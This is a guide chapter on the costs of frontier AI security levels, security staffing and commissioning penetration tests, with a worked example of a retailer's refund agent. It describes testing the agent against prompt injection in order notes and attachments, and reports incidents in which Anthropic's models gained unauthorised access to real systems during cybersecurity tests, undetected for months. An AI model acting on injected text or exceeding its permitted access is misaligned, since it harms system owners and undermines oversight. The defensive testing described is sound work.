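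Some of the necessary chips are not yet on the market. SL5 calls for AI chips that protect the model even if an attacker controls the computer they are in. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, part of this protection depends on the computer's main processor, and commercial chips are not designed to resist physical attacks. A chipmaker has to add the missing features before it finalises a design, so developers need to negotiate years before delivery. The standard mentions a possible alternative, in which the developer runs only blocks of operations that its engineers have checked and found unable to leak data, alone or in combination. This would make the developer less dependent on the chipmaker but could complicate its software.

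Vetting is expensive partly because few people pass it. Only staff in the highest of five vetting grades may enter the secure areas unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. If a cooling unit fails, one of them must accompany the repair technician. The company rescreens these employees every 13 months. Even so, Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough to stop a foreign state from placing or recruiting an insider. Such a company might need access to government clearances, which it cannot simply buy.

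Data from outside the company, including training data, also has to wait in a physically separate area until software has screened it for hidden attacks. People then review what the software flags. If it flagged one in a thousand of a billion documents, and each took a minute to review, the review would take almost 17,000 hours, or about eight working years for one person. The standard allows a company to review a sample instead. It also acknowledges that the best screening available is not good enough against sophisticated attackers, so an SL5 budget would have to include research that may not succeed.

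Several open questions could change the total considerably. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether the enclaves need separate racks, rooms or buildings, whether the racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding, or whether any long-distance connection can be made safe from the most capable states. If none can, a developer may have to concentrate its largest training runs in one place that has enough electricity for them. The first version of the standard also leaves out most of the measures that SL5 shares with existing government rules for classified systems, so pricing everything in it would still underestimate the cost of SL5.

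A prototype may produce better figures. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from a programme that trains AI safety researchers, describes the task force's plan to build a prototype SL5 data centre with frontier developers. The work includes testing isolated networks, measuring how productive researchers are on them and looking for cheaper designs. If the builders publish their costs, these could be the first measured prices for any part of SL5.

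### What slower work costs

Security measures also take up working time, which is easy to leave out of a security budget. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who studied the protection of unpublished AI techniques, expect little disruption at levels 1 and 2. They think a company at level 3 would probably still be recognisable. At levels 4 and 5, restrictions on travel, communication and access to information are likely to change how the whole organisation works. Protecting techniques probably takes up more working time than protecting weights, because it restricts the conversations and documents that researchers use all day.

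Weight security still slows down anyone who needs direct access to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues forbid interactive coding inside the enclaves, so a researcher cannot type a command, look at the result and try another. All code must be tested and cryptographically signed before it runs there. If this increased the time needed to change a program and see the result from ten minutes to two hours, a researcher could try four changes in an eight-hour day instead of 48.

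Some safety research would also become harder. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, need direct access to the weights, so they would have to work in the enclaves. To reduce the disruption, the standard lets researchers and models run experimental code in confined machines elsewhere on the isolated network. This helps with experiments that use only the model's answers, but not with those that change or inspect the model itself.

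A slowdown can cost more than the measures that cause it. If a developer has 500 researchers who each cost $1 million a year, and new restrictions make them 10% less productive, the developer loses $50 million a year. If the retailer has ten programmers at $150,000 each, the same slowdown costs it $150,000 a year. These figures are invented, and the task force's plan to measure productivity suggests that good real figures don't exist yet.

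The retailer can avoid most of this disruption by choosing carefully where to apply a restriction. Requiring a second person to approve changes to the refund cap interrupts two people a few times a year, while requiring the same approval for every change to the help page's wording interrupts the whole team every day and protects very little.

For a frontier developer, the cost also depends on what its competitors do. Nevo argues that a company that invests heavily in security puts itself at a disadvantage if other market leaders do not do the same. If every leading American developer slowed down by 10%, none would fall behind the others, but all might lose ground to foreign rivals. The same security measures could therefore cost a developer less under a common rule than if it adopted them alone.

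### Prices from comparable schemes

The US Defense Department has published the most detailed prices for anything resembling a ladder of security levels. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, has three levels for companies that handle sensitive but unclassified defence information. The department's 2024 rule includes these approximate estimates:

| CMMC level | Smaller company | Larger company | What the estimate covers |
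|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, self-assessment | $6,000 | $4,000 | Checking 15 basic requirements each year |
| Level 2, self-assessment | $37,000 | $49,000 | Checking 110 requirements over a three-year cycle |
| Level 2, outside assessment | $105,000 | $118,000 | The same, with an outside assessor |
| Level 3, assessment | $10,000 | $41,000 | A government check of 24 further requirements |
| Level 3, engineering | $2.7 million at first, plus $490,000 in recurring costs | $21.1 million at first, plus $4.1 million in recurring costs | Putting the 24 further requirements in place |

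The department's estimate for a larger company is about 180 times as high for Level 3 ($21.1 million) as for Level 2 ($118,000), but the two figures aren't directly comparable because only the Level 3 figure includes engineering. The department left out the cost of putting the Level 1 and Level 2 requirements in place because earlier rules already obliged contractors to meet them. The Level 3 assessment alone costs less than an outside assessment at Level 2, because it covers only the additional requirements. A company that has none of the Level 2 measures would face a large bill that does not appear in the table.

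The Level 3 engineering estimates are the most useful here because Level 3 is meant to protect against state-backed hackers, among others. The estimate for a larger company averages almost $900,000 for each of the 24 requirements and is nearly eight times the estimate for a smaller company. A single price for SL3 or SL4 would be misleading because costs would also vary with an organisation's size. However, CMMC levels do not correspond to RAND's levels of the same number, and a contractor's office network is very different from a data centre full of AI chips. The estimates are also forecasts that the department made for a regulation, not records of what companies paid.

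Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, has seven grades of assurance. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that an evaluation cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars at the second grade and several hundred thousand at the fourth. The cost rose by a factor of a few over two grades, a much smaller increase than the apparent jump in CMMC. But these sums pay for examining a product and documenting its security, and a company may have to spend much more on making it secure.

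The operating-system kernel seL4 is an example of how much work very high assurance can take. A kernel is the core program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs apart. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) describes a mathematical proof that about 8,700 lines of code do what their specification requires. The team spent about 2.2 person-years designing and writing the kernel and about 20 on the proof, including nine on tools and methods that others could reuse. They estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take about six person-years. The proof relies on assumptions about the hardware and does not protect against a bribed employee.

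Proving code correct takes so much labor that designers of highly secure systems try to keep them small. Nevo notes that a leading AI company can have billions of lines of code. At six person-years for every 8,700 lines, a proof for just one billion lines would take about 690,000 person-years. A developer could feasibly prove the correctness of a small device that guards the exit from a Weight Enclave, but not of all the software its researchers use.

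The price per square metre of an accredited secure room (SCIF) is a poor guide to the cost of an SL5 building, because a SCIF is often an ordinary office with desks and a few computers. That price would leave out most of what makes an AI data centre difficult to build, including the power supply, the cooling and the shielding of thousands of racks.

The best-known multiplier of this kind comes from Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), which says that one step up in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the step before. The cost includes spare computers and the time of engineers who could have been building something else. The multiplier is a rule from experience, without supporting data, and it concerns accidental failures, which don't adapt to new defenses as attackers do. There seems to be no evidence-based equivalent for RAND's levels, so anyone who budgets for SL4 by multiplying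 the cost of SL3 by ten or 100 is guessing.

### Why the bill may be smaller

Some of the steepest costs come from retrofitting security. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy institute IAPS, argues that building security into data centres from the outset is simpler and more cost-effective, and that some features are impossible to add later. Shielding an empty hall, for example, is much easier than shielding one full of running machines. Data-centre operators are planning to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, which means many halls are still at the design stage, when changing the drawings is enough.

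If SL5 facilities cost $30 billion, a number within Nevo's range, that would be a tenth of one year's investment of $300 billion. The extra cost of security would be even lower, because the industry would have bought many of the same chips and power lines anyway.

Developers can share part of the cost. If ten of them need the same security feature in a chip, and designing it costs $200 million, each could pay $20 million. A common standard saves each company from working out the requirements itself. The retailer already shares costs when it rents a model, because the supplier spreads the cost of guarding the weights over all its customers. But sharing can create the common weakness that makes extra layers less useful, since one flaw in a shared chip may expose all ten developers that rely on it.

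Limiting what a facility does can also make a high security level cheaper. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities that run finished models but do not train new ones, and it claims that developers could build them now with proven technology. RAND's 2024 report judged SL5 not yet achievable. The newer report is probably more optimistic because its facilities would do so little. Their software stays fixed, few people can enter, and devices called data diodes let information flow in only one direction. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that these constraints make them unsuitable for many other uses. A research laboratory that changes its code every day might lose more in work than it saved on construction.

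AI may also make some security work cheaper, for example by reducing the labour of rewriting old programs or proving that new ones are correct. Nevo cites a survey in which the share of companies using AI-powered cybersecurity systems rose from 17% in May 2023 to 55% in August 2024, but these figures don't show whether the companies saved money. Nevo also expects attackers to adopt new tools faster than defenders, who have to test and approve them first. AI could therefore reduce the cost of a given set of security measures while increasing the number of measures needed.

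The cheapest measures often come early and stop many attacks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe their first two levels as basic security hygiene that most organisations could introduce quickly. The second login factor that defeated the Instagram attackers and the cap on refunds are two such measures. The retailer can therefore estimate the cost of each step separately instead of the cost of a whole level. If a sign-in requirement and a refund cap take a programmer two weeks, while a new monitoring system takes a team six months, the retailer can have the first two running long before it has to decide on the third.

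## Staffing a security team

Most security measures also need staff. A monitoring system, for example, is of little use unless someone reads its alerts and can act on them. Pay took up 39% of the average security budget, more than any other category, according to the *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025) from IANS, an American firm that advises chief information security officers. How many people an organisation needs depends on the security level it has chosen, how much of the work it can outsource, and whether it needs staff on duty around the clock.

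### What the team does

| Work | What it involves | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Security architecture | Designing systems so that one failure does not expose everything | Keeping the refund cap in the payment software, out of the model's reach |
| Identity and access | Giving people and programs accounts, and removing permissions they no longer need | Closing a support worker's account on the day they leave |
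| Vulnerability management | Finding flaws and installing updates | Updating the software behind the help page |
| Detection and response | Spotting intrusions, containing them and restoring service | Noticing a burst of refunds to one card and switching off the tool |
| Insider risk | Screening staff and following up reports of worrying behaviour | Asking why somebody raised the refund cap |
| Supplier review | Checking companies whose products or staff can reach the system | Finding out how long the model's supplier keeps customers' chats |
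| Physical security | Controlling access to buildings and machines | Disabling a stolen laptop |
| Model access and agent permissions | Deciding who can use or copy a model, and what each AI agent can reach | Limiting a session to the signed-in customer's record |

In a small company, one person does most of this work. That person should start with access, updates and incident response, because these protect all of the company's systems. Architecture comes first when the company is building something new, but the retailer may need only a few days of a specialist's time while it designs the agent.

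A small company can also address insider threats before it hires a specialist by setting up a simple way to report concerns, which costs very little. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking information out of their organisations. In almost 40% of the cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Thieves are probably harder to spot than this figure suggests, since many employees behave oddly and never steal anything.

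Agents need accounts and permissions much as employees do, but a company can create hundreds of agents in an afternoon. Somebody has to keep a list of the agents, the tools each one can use and the person responsible for it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown traditional ways of controlling and monitoring access. The retailer has only one agent, so whoever manages staff accounts can also manage the agent's account, provided they understand prompt injection.

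### What to buy and what to keep

RAND advises organisations at SL1 and SL2 to use existing login systems without modifying them, because a home-made system is more likely to add flaws than to fix any. It also allows an outside company to provide SL2's round-the-clock response team. IANS found that smaller firms often buy this kind of service. Most companies can also hire outside testers when they need them.

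Decisions that depend on knowing the business are harder to outsource. An outside analyst can see that refunds have suddenly tripled, but may not know that the retailer recalled a faulty kettle that morning. The retailer should therefore decide for itself what the agent can do, who has access and when to turn it off.

A security supplier also adds to the attack surface. At SL3, any supplier that could reach sensitive material must be about as secure as the organisation itself. A group showed this risk in April 2026 when it used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

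Frontier developers lose many of their opportunities to outsource at higher security levels, just as they start to need a much larger security team. At SL3, no outside service may have access to the weights. RAND doubts that standard cloud services can provide the isolation that SL4 requires. At SL5, all software has to come from the developer itself or an extremely reliable source.

### How RAND's requirements grow

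| Level | Size of the team | Experience | Examples of its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person may be enough | Able to handle a rudimentary breach | Looks for flaws at least once a year |
| SL2 | No minimum, but someone on call at all hours | Qualified to respond to breaches | Reviews new suppliers; sends staff fake phishing messages |
| SL3 | Two dozen people or 5% of all staff, whichever is larger | At least one person who has worked hands-on with state-level attacks | Runs an insider-risk programme; checks samples of sensitive activity by hand |
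| SL4 | About 100 or more | At least ten people with such experience, in both attack and defence | Finds major software flaws that nobody has reported |
| SL5 | No new minimum | Top specialists in finding unknown flaws | Searches full-time for flaws that could expose the weights |

The 5% rule determines the size of the security team once a company has more than 480 employees. A developer with 3,000 employees would need 150 security staff at SL3, which is more than the 100 that RAND suggests for SL4. For a company of that size, the harder part of moving to SL4 is finding the ten people with experience of state-level attacks. The United States had 192,900 information security analyst jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts*, but probably only a small share of those analysts have worked for or against an intelligence service. The developer could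 advertise for most of its team, but might have to recruit these ten from governments and a few large technology companies.

The minimum of two dozen security staff is hardest for small companies with valuable models to meet. A start-up with 100 employees would need almost a quarter of them to work on security. RAND's minimums are round numbers, and nobody has measured how much safer the twenty-fourth person makes the weights. A start-up with 20 excellent security staff may well be safer than one with 24 average ones.

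### The cost of round-the-clock cover

A year has 8,760 hours. A full-time employee works about 1,750 of them after holidays, sickness and training, so keeping one seat occupied at all times takes five people. An analyst investigating an intrusion cannot also watch for the next one, so a team that wants continuous cover should plan for two seats. That takes ten people, or $2 million a year assuming each costs $200,000.

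Ten people are not quite enough to staff two seats around the clock. Each seat needs 8,760 hours a year, and five employees provide 8,750. If analysts spend half an hour handing over at each of three daily shift changes, every seat needs nearly 550 more hours a year, or about a third of another employee.

The assumed cost of $200,000 per person is a little high for ordinary analysts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports a median wage of $129,180 in May 2025. If benefits, payroll taxes and equipment added 40% (an invented figure), a typical analyst would cost about $181,000. With the same 40% added, a team of nine such analysts and one manager on the median wage for IT managers, $175,140, would cost about $1.87 million. But the best-paid tenth of analysts earn more than $199,850 before benefits, so $200,000 is too low for the specialists that SL4 requires.

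SL2 only requires someone to be on call, which is much cheaper. The analyst sleeps at home and an automatic alert wakes them. This works if the software recognises the attack and the attacker can't do much harm before the analyst logs in. Suppose the retailer's software limits the agent to $500 of refunds an hour in total. If an attack went unnoticed for an eight-hour night, the retailer would lose at most $4,000. Spending $1 million a year on an occupied seat to prevent that would make no sense unless the same analyst was also protecting something far more valuable.

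Guards cost more than one might expect because a site needs them around the clock. RAND suggests hourly sweeps for intruders at SL3. If each sweep takes 12 minutes, they add up to 1,752 hours a year, or one full-time job. SL5 requires several armed guards at all times, and keeping even two on duty means employing ten.

### What companies spend

The 2025 budget survey by IANS and Artico Search, a firm that recruits security executives, covered 587 heads of security, 88% of them in the United States. Their security budgets averaged 0.69% of revenue and 10.9% of IT spending. Budgets grew by an average of 4%, down from 8% the year before. The 2026 edition surveyed 500 US security executives, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* reports that median growth was flat and 55% had kept their budgets level or cut them. IANS's *Large Enterprise CISOs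 Face Budget and Expectations Disconnect* (2026) covers 355 heads of security at companies with revenue above $1 billion. Their budgets grew more slowly in 2025, while their responsibilities expanded.

By contrast, Cognizant's *Cybersecurity's new AI baseline* (2026) found that 97% of the 201 senior US security leaders it polled said their budgets had risen over the past year. Cognizant sells technology services, so it has an interest in reporting that spending is rising without solving the problem. IANS's figures are probably a better guide, because its survey is larger and has found slow growth for several years. IANS and Artico aren't neutral either, since IANS sells advice to heads of security and Artico finds them jobs.

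For retailers, the closest comparison is *CISO Benchmark 2026*, a survey of 201 heads of security in retail and hospitality by the industry group RH-ISAC and IANS. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* reports that, on average, companies in the survey spent 0.75% of revenue on security and 3.9% on IT, and that security averaged 5.8% of the IT budget.

These averages imply conflicting budgets for a single company. If the retailer has revenue of $100 million, the first implies a security budget of $750,000. The other two together imply an IT budget of $3.9 million and a security budget of about $226,000. Averages of companies' ratios can conflict like this when a few companies spend far more than the rest, or when different companies answer different questions. The retailer can use survey averages to check whether its budget is unusual, but not to determine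 what its own risks require.

Even $750,000 would not pay for one round-the-clock seat. A company that spent 0.75% of its revenue on security and 39% of that on staff would need revenue of about $340 million to employ the five people for that seat, and it would have no staff for other security work. This expense is the best argument for buying the service. If a provider spent $2 million a year on two seats and served 40 customers, each customer's share would be $50,000 before the provider's profit and other costs.

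Small teams also report the worst staff shortages. Only 11% of the heads of security in IANS's 2025 survey called their teams adequately staffed, with 6% saying so in teams of fewer than ten people and 22% in teams of 100 or more. In the smaller teams, 29% said they were significantly understaffed, compared with 2% in the larger ones. Managers' incentive to say they need more people doesn't explain the gap, because managers of large teams have it too.

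Companies have been adding tools faster than people. Software's share of the average security budget rose from 29% in 2025 to 35% in 2026, two percentage points below the share for staff. Steve Martano, a partner at Artico, said in the 2025 report that heads of security had money for tools but not for the staff to use them fully. He has an interest in saying this because he recruits such staff, but the trend fits his account. AI may free some analysts' time, though 69% of the executives in the 2026 survey did not expect it to reduce their existing headcount.

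### Anthropic's temporary reassignment

In April 2026, Anthropic decided that the risks to its systems were growing faster than its defences. Its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and the company was adding infrastructure quickly. The security team directed a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers moved from training models to safeguards and security. Product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to normal work, and most had done so by early summer.

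If the 150 engineers each spent three months on this at $200,000 a year, their work cost $7.5 million. The real cost was probably higher, because AI companies pay well and the delayed features would have earned money. Anthropic did not give the size of its permanent security team, and some of the 150 worked on reliability or privacy, so readers can't tell from this number whether the company meets RAND's requirements for SL3 or SL4.

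The engineers and researchers reduced the number of accounts with standing access to the weights or customer data, blocked outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default, and retired old configurations. Many of these jobs require knowledge of the product's code, which an outside security firm would have to learn first. Reassigning product engineers is a sensible way to clear a backlog, but somebody has to maintain the improvements after those engineers leave.

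The effort also missed an important area. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and an outside company had mistakenly left internet access open in its test environment. According to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar, the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Until then, it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the tests. Extra engineers could not close this gap because their assignments did not cover it.

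### Who can stop a launch

If the head of security reports to the executive responsible for launching a product, that executive can ignore a warning without anyone else hearing about it. Reporting directly to the chief executive, with access to the board, makes this harder. At a small retailer, the security lead may have to report to the head of technology, but should still be able to take a serious disagreement to the owner. Because a senior person could be the one misusing access, RAND's SL4 also calls for employees to have instructions for reporting suspected misuse to someone outside the organisation, such as the FBI.

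Stopping a live system and blocking a launch require different rules. The analyst on call should be able to switch off the refund tool at night without asking anyone, because a false alarm only delays some refunds until morning. There is more time to debate a launch, so the retailer could let its security lead block one until the chief executive overrules the decision and accepts the risk in writing.

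At SL4, RAND gives the security team a veto over network, product and workplace decisions that could weaken security, even when the business has good reasons for them. The team may block too much, because people blame it for a breach but rarely for a useful product that never shipped. This risk is easier to justify for the weights of a frontier model, which nobody can retrieve after a theft, than for a refund tool whose mistakes the retailer can usually afford.

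In Cognizant's poll, 82% of security leaders said their organisation had paused an AI deployment over security concerns in the past year, although a pause could mean anything from an afternoon's delay to a cancelled product.

Clear responsibility also seems to make security leaders more confident. IANS (2026) surveyed 113 heads of security about AI risk. Among those who were optimistic about managing it over the next two years, 74% said their company had clearly defined who was responsible for AI governance, compared with 40% of the pessimists, and 81% controlled the AI security budget, compared with 50% of the pessimists. The survey did not test whether the optimists' companies were any safer. But naming one responsible person takes little effort and prevents arguments during an incident about who decides.

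### Signs of a team that exists only on paper

An organisation can have a head of security, a written policy and expensive software and still get very little security work done. Unread alerts are the clearest sign. If the software produces 300 alerts a day and each takes ten minutes to check, the work takes 50 hours a day, but two analysts on duty around the clock provide only 48. The team would fall behind by 12 alerts a day, or almost 4,400 a year, unless analysts started closing alerts without reading them properly. A manager can check for this by picking ten alerts from last month and asking who closed each one and why.

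Staff can also wrongly dismiss alerts. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing warnings.

A growing list of exceptions to security rules is another bad sign. A company may delay an old server's updates for a month because they would break an important program. If managers approve five such exceptions a month and close two, the list grows by 36 in a year, and each one may give an attacker a way in. Every exception should have an owner and an expiry date. RAND applies a similar rule to people at SL3, requiring employees to renew their access periodically.

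The team should also rehearse its response. On a quiet Sunday, the retailer could tell the analyst on call that the agent is paying false refunds, and time how long it takes to switch the tool off. If the only person with the password can't be reached, the retailer can give a second person access before a real attack.

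## Commissioning penetration tests and red-team exercises

People who build a system tend to test it for the failures they have already thought of. Organisations therefore pay outsiders to attack it and explain how they got in. The findings depend on the kind of test, how much access the testers have and how long they work.

### What each kind of test can show

| Test | What happens | What it can show | What it can miss |
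|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Software compares systems with a list of known flaws | Missing updates and common configuration errors | New flaws, and errors peculiar to one company |
| Penetration test | Specialists try to break in within an agreed scope and time | That an attacker could use a particular flaw, and with what damage | Anything outside the scope, or that takes longer to find |
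| Red-team exercise | Specialists pursue a goal, such as copying the customer database, without most staff knowing | Whether the organisation notices an attack and stops it | Other routes to the same goal |
| Bug bounty | The company pays outsiders for each valid flaw they report | Flaws that take an unusual skill or idea to find | Parts of the system that nobody chose to examine |
| Audit | An independent examiner compares records and practices with a standard or with the company's claims | Whether the safeguards exist and staff use them | Whether a skilled attacker could get past them |

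Scans are cheap enough to run every month, but they miss many flaws. For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) hired ten security professionals to test the computer science networks of a large research university. The networks had about 8,000 machines, and the university already required monthly scans. The professionals found 49 distinct flaws, and each professional found at least one that gave control of a system.

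### From the goal to the retest

An engagement starts with a goal more specific than "test our AI agent." The retailer could ask whether someone with an ordinary customer account can read another customer's record or get a refund above the cap.

The goal determines the scope, which lists the systems testers may attack and the actions they must avoid. Lin and colleagues allowed attacks on 12 named sections of the network and excluded everything else, including outside suppliers. They also banned phishing and anything likely to cause an outage, destroy data or lock people out of their accounts.

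Testers need written authorisation, because breaking into a computer without the owner's permission is a crime in most countries. The retailer can only authorise attacks on its own systems. Its model supplier and payment company have to agree separately to any test that involves their systems, and a supplier that isn't warned may mistake the test for abuse and close the retailer's account. The authorisation should name the testers, the dates and a person who can stop the test at any hour.

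The retailer also has to decide how much to tell the testers. Telling them nothing is realistic, but they then spend expensive days discovering things that a programmer could have explained in an hour. A real attacker may have months for this. Lin and colleagues gave an AI agent hints about four flaws it had missed. It found each flaw at least once, but rarely when the hints were vague. This suggests that the agent's main difficulty was knowing where to look, though the evidence is weak because they made only one attempt at each level of detail. The retailer would probably get the best value by giving testers a customer account and the design documents.

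Most penetration tests last one to two weeks. The retailer should stop changing the agent during that time, so that the results apply to the version it plans to launch.

Testers rate each flaw by severity. Lin and colleagues gave a critical flaw eight points, a high one five, a medium one three, a low one two and an informational one one point. Adding up the points can mislead a buyer, because three medium flaws score nine, more than one critical flaw that exposes the whole customer database. It is safer to agree in advance what each grade means and how quickly the company must fix flaws of that grade. For the refund agent, "critical" might mean that one customer can read everyone's records, and the company would have to fix the flaw before launch. If the retailer waits until the results arrive to decide this, the people who want to launch will have a reason to argue for a lower grade.

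The testers' report should explain how to reproduce each flaw, what damage it could cause and how to repair it. It should list what the testers did not examine, so that readers can tell a secure component from one that nobody tested. Testers should report critical flaws on the day they find them.

After the repairs, the testers retry the original attack and variations on it, since a hasty repair may block only the exact version in the report. The person who approves the launch then needs a list of any remaining flaws.

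### What an AI product adds

A test of the refund agent has to cover its tools, permissions and data connections, and its response to hostile text.

The testers can start by assuming that an attacker fully controls the model, the worst case David C advises designers to plan for. They bypass the model and send requests directly to the lookup and refund software. If the software blocks a request for another customer's record, it will normally do so every time, and the result still holds after the supplier updates the model.

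Next, the testers list every source of text that the agent reads, such as order notes and attachments, and who can write to each one. They then measure how often hostile text from each source changes what the agent does. They have to repeat these tests because the model can respond differently to the same message. If a message worked 10% of the time, a single attempt would probably miss the problem, but 30 attempts would have a 96% chance of revealing it.

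Testers can learn more by measuring the model and the surrounding software separately. Suppose that in 300 attempts the model requests an improper refund 12 times, and the software blocks all 12. The retailer has lost no money, but it has learned that the model is fairly easy to fool and that it depends on the refund cap to prevent losses. The testers should also check whether the attempts were logged and set off an alert. They should count how many genuine requests the agent refuses too, because an agent that refused everyone would pass all the other tests.

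Most of this work can use a copy of the system, with invented customers and a payment service that moves no money.

### A quotation in tester-days

Testing firms often quote by the day. A buyer can compare a quotation with the supplier rates that some governments publish for public contracts. Lin and colleagues paid each professional a flat $2,000 for about ten hours of work, or roughly $1,600 for an eight-hour day. They were paying individuals for a research study, so a firm might charge more. The quotation below uses the $1,600 day rate with an invented number of days.

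| Work | Tester-days | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and authorisation | 1 | $1,600 |
| Website, sign-in and servers | 4 | $6,400 |
| The agent's tools, permissions and data connections | 3 | $4,800 |
| Repeated tests with hostile text | 2 | $3,200 |
| Report | 2 | $3,200 |
| Retest | 1 | $1,600 |
| Total | 13 | $20,800 |

Wages set a rough lower limit on the price. Lin and colleagues cite average pay of $125,034 a year for an American penetration tester, or about $60 an hour. Thirteen days at that wage cost $6,240, before insurance, tools and the days when testers have no client. A firm that offers all this work for $5,000 probably plans to run only a scan.

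The refund cap reduced the expected loss from false refunds to $500 a year, so a $20,800 test cannot pay for itself by preventing them. It might pay for itself by protecting the customer records. If a breach would cost $2 million, and the test and repairs reduced its annual probability from 3% to 1.5%, they would save an expected $30,000 in the first year. The retailer should ask the testers to spend most of their time looking for ways an attacker could reach the records.

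### What a clean result proves

Suppose that testers make 300 attempts to manipulate the agent and none succeeds. If each attempt had a probability *p* of success, the chance of this result would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If testers see no successes in 300 trials, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 1%, because at any higher rate they would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing one. This follows the rule of three: after *n* trials without a success, the upper bound is about 3/*n*. Lowering the bound to 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a success.

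The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that the testers drew them at random from the situations the agent will face. If they sent 30 messages ten times each, they made 300 attempts but tested only 30 messages, so the upper bound for a new message would be closer to 10%.

A determined attacker searches for messages that defeat the agent rather than sending them at random. Suppose that one message in 100,000 works. A test with 300 random messages would miss it 99.7% of the time, but an attacker who found it after weeks of trying could use it repeatedly. The 1% bound helps estimate how often the agent will fail with ordinary customers, but it does not cover this attacker. To assess that risk, the retailer needs to know how much skilled effort failed to defeat the agent. It would learn more from a report that two specialists with the source code spent ten days without reaching the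 records than from a success rate.

Even skilled testers miss most of the flaws. In the university test, no professional reported more than 13 valid flaws, about a quarter of the 49 that the group found. Most testers found the same two flaws, but most of the others appeared in only one or two testers' reports.

The overlap between testers' findings can help estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose one tester finds ten flaws and another, working separately, finds eight, with two in common. The second tester found a fifth of the first tester's flaws, so those eight may be about a fifth of the total, which would then be 40. Together they have found 16, leaving about 24. The true number is probably higher, because both testers are likely to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones. If two testers return very different lists, the system needs more testing.

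### Tests at higher security levels

At SL1, RAND asks only for internal reviews. At SL2, an accredited outside firm must review and penetration-test the system before the organisation considers it secure. The organisation also runs a bug bounty so that anyone else can report vulnerabilities.

SL3 requires continuous penetration tests, including attempts to enter the buildings, and an elite, well-funded outside team. The team receives the system's design and code, employee credentials so it can imitate an insider, and any other access that would help it test more of the system. The testers attack each of the two independent security layers separately, and if either one fails, RAND considers the whole system to have failed. Five specialists working for three months would put in about 300 days of work between them. At an invented rate of $2,500 a day each, they would cost $750,000, or 36 times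 as much as the retailer's test.

At SL4, the outside team needs a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services. The developer also runs software that continually tries to copy itself and contact an internet address from inside the protected installation. If the software ever gets through, the isolation has failed.

Customers and governments rarely see the results of such tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine developers' confidential information and publish their conclusions. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. These levels are separate from RAND's security levels. A developer could have SL4 security but only an AAL-1 audit, and outsiders would still rely heavily on information the company supplied.

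Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the organisation as a whole. AAL-4 audits could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. Several of the report's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain business from the proposal. However, Brundage and colleagues do see auditors' financial dependence on the companies they audit as a problem, and recommend disclosure of financial ties and rules to stop companies choosing auditors for their leniency.

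Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because AI systems change constantly. They want each conclusion to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. The retailer could apply the same rule to its penetration test and treat the results for hostile text as expired when the supplier replaces the model.

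### AI agents as testers

Lin and colleagues also ran AI agents on the university's network. The most successful was ARTEMIS, a system they had built in which a supervising model gives tasks to several other models at once. One version, which combined models from different companies, found nine valid flaws in ten hours and scored higher than nine of the ten professionals. Another version, which used only OpenAI's GPT-5, found six valid flaws and scored higher than five of the professionals.

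The AI version that came second overall in the study cost $59 an hour, almost the same as a professional's wage of $60. The study's headline figure of $18 an hour is for the weaker version. Both AI prices cover only the use of the models, although a researcher watched the agents throughout and could stop them. If that person cost $60 an hour, even the weaker version would come to $78. The agents could still be cheaper in practice, because one person may be able to watch several of them and a testing firm charges clients far more than it pays in wages.

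The agents also raised more false alarms than the professionals. Five of the cheap version's 11 reports and two of the better version's 11 were wrong, while eight of the ten professionals made no false reports. ARTEMIS once reported a successful login when the website had sent it back to the login page. Somebody has to check every report, which adds to the cost.

People and agents missed different flaws. Eight professionals found a serious flaw through a graphical interface that ARTEMIS struggled to use. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on because their browsers would not open its page. A company that can afford both kinds of tester would probably find more flaws by splitting its budget between them than by spending it all on one.

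The study was small, and its conditions were easier than those of a real attack. The IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked. The scoring also rewarded technical complexity, which matters less to a buyer than the damage a flaw could cause, but the better version of ARTEMIS would still have come second on severity alone. The models date from 2025, so current ones may do considerably better.

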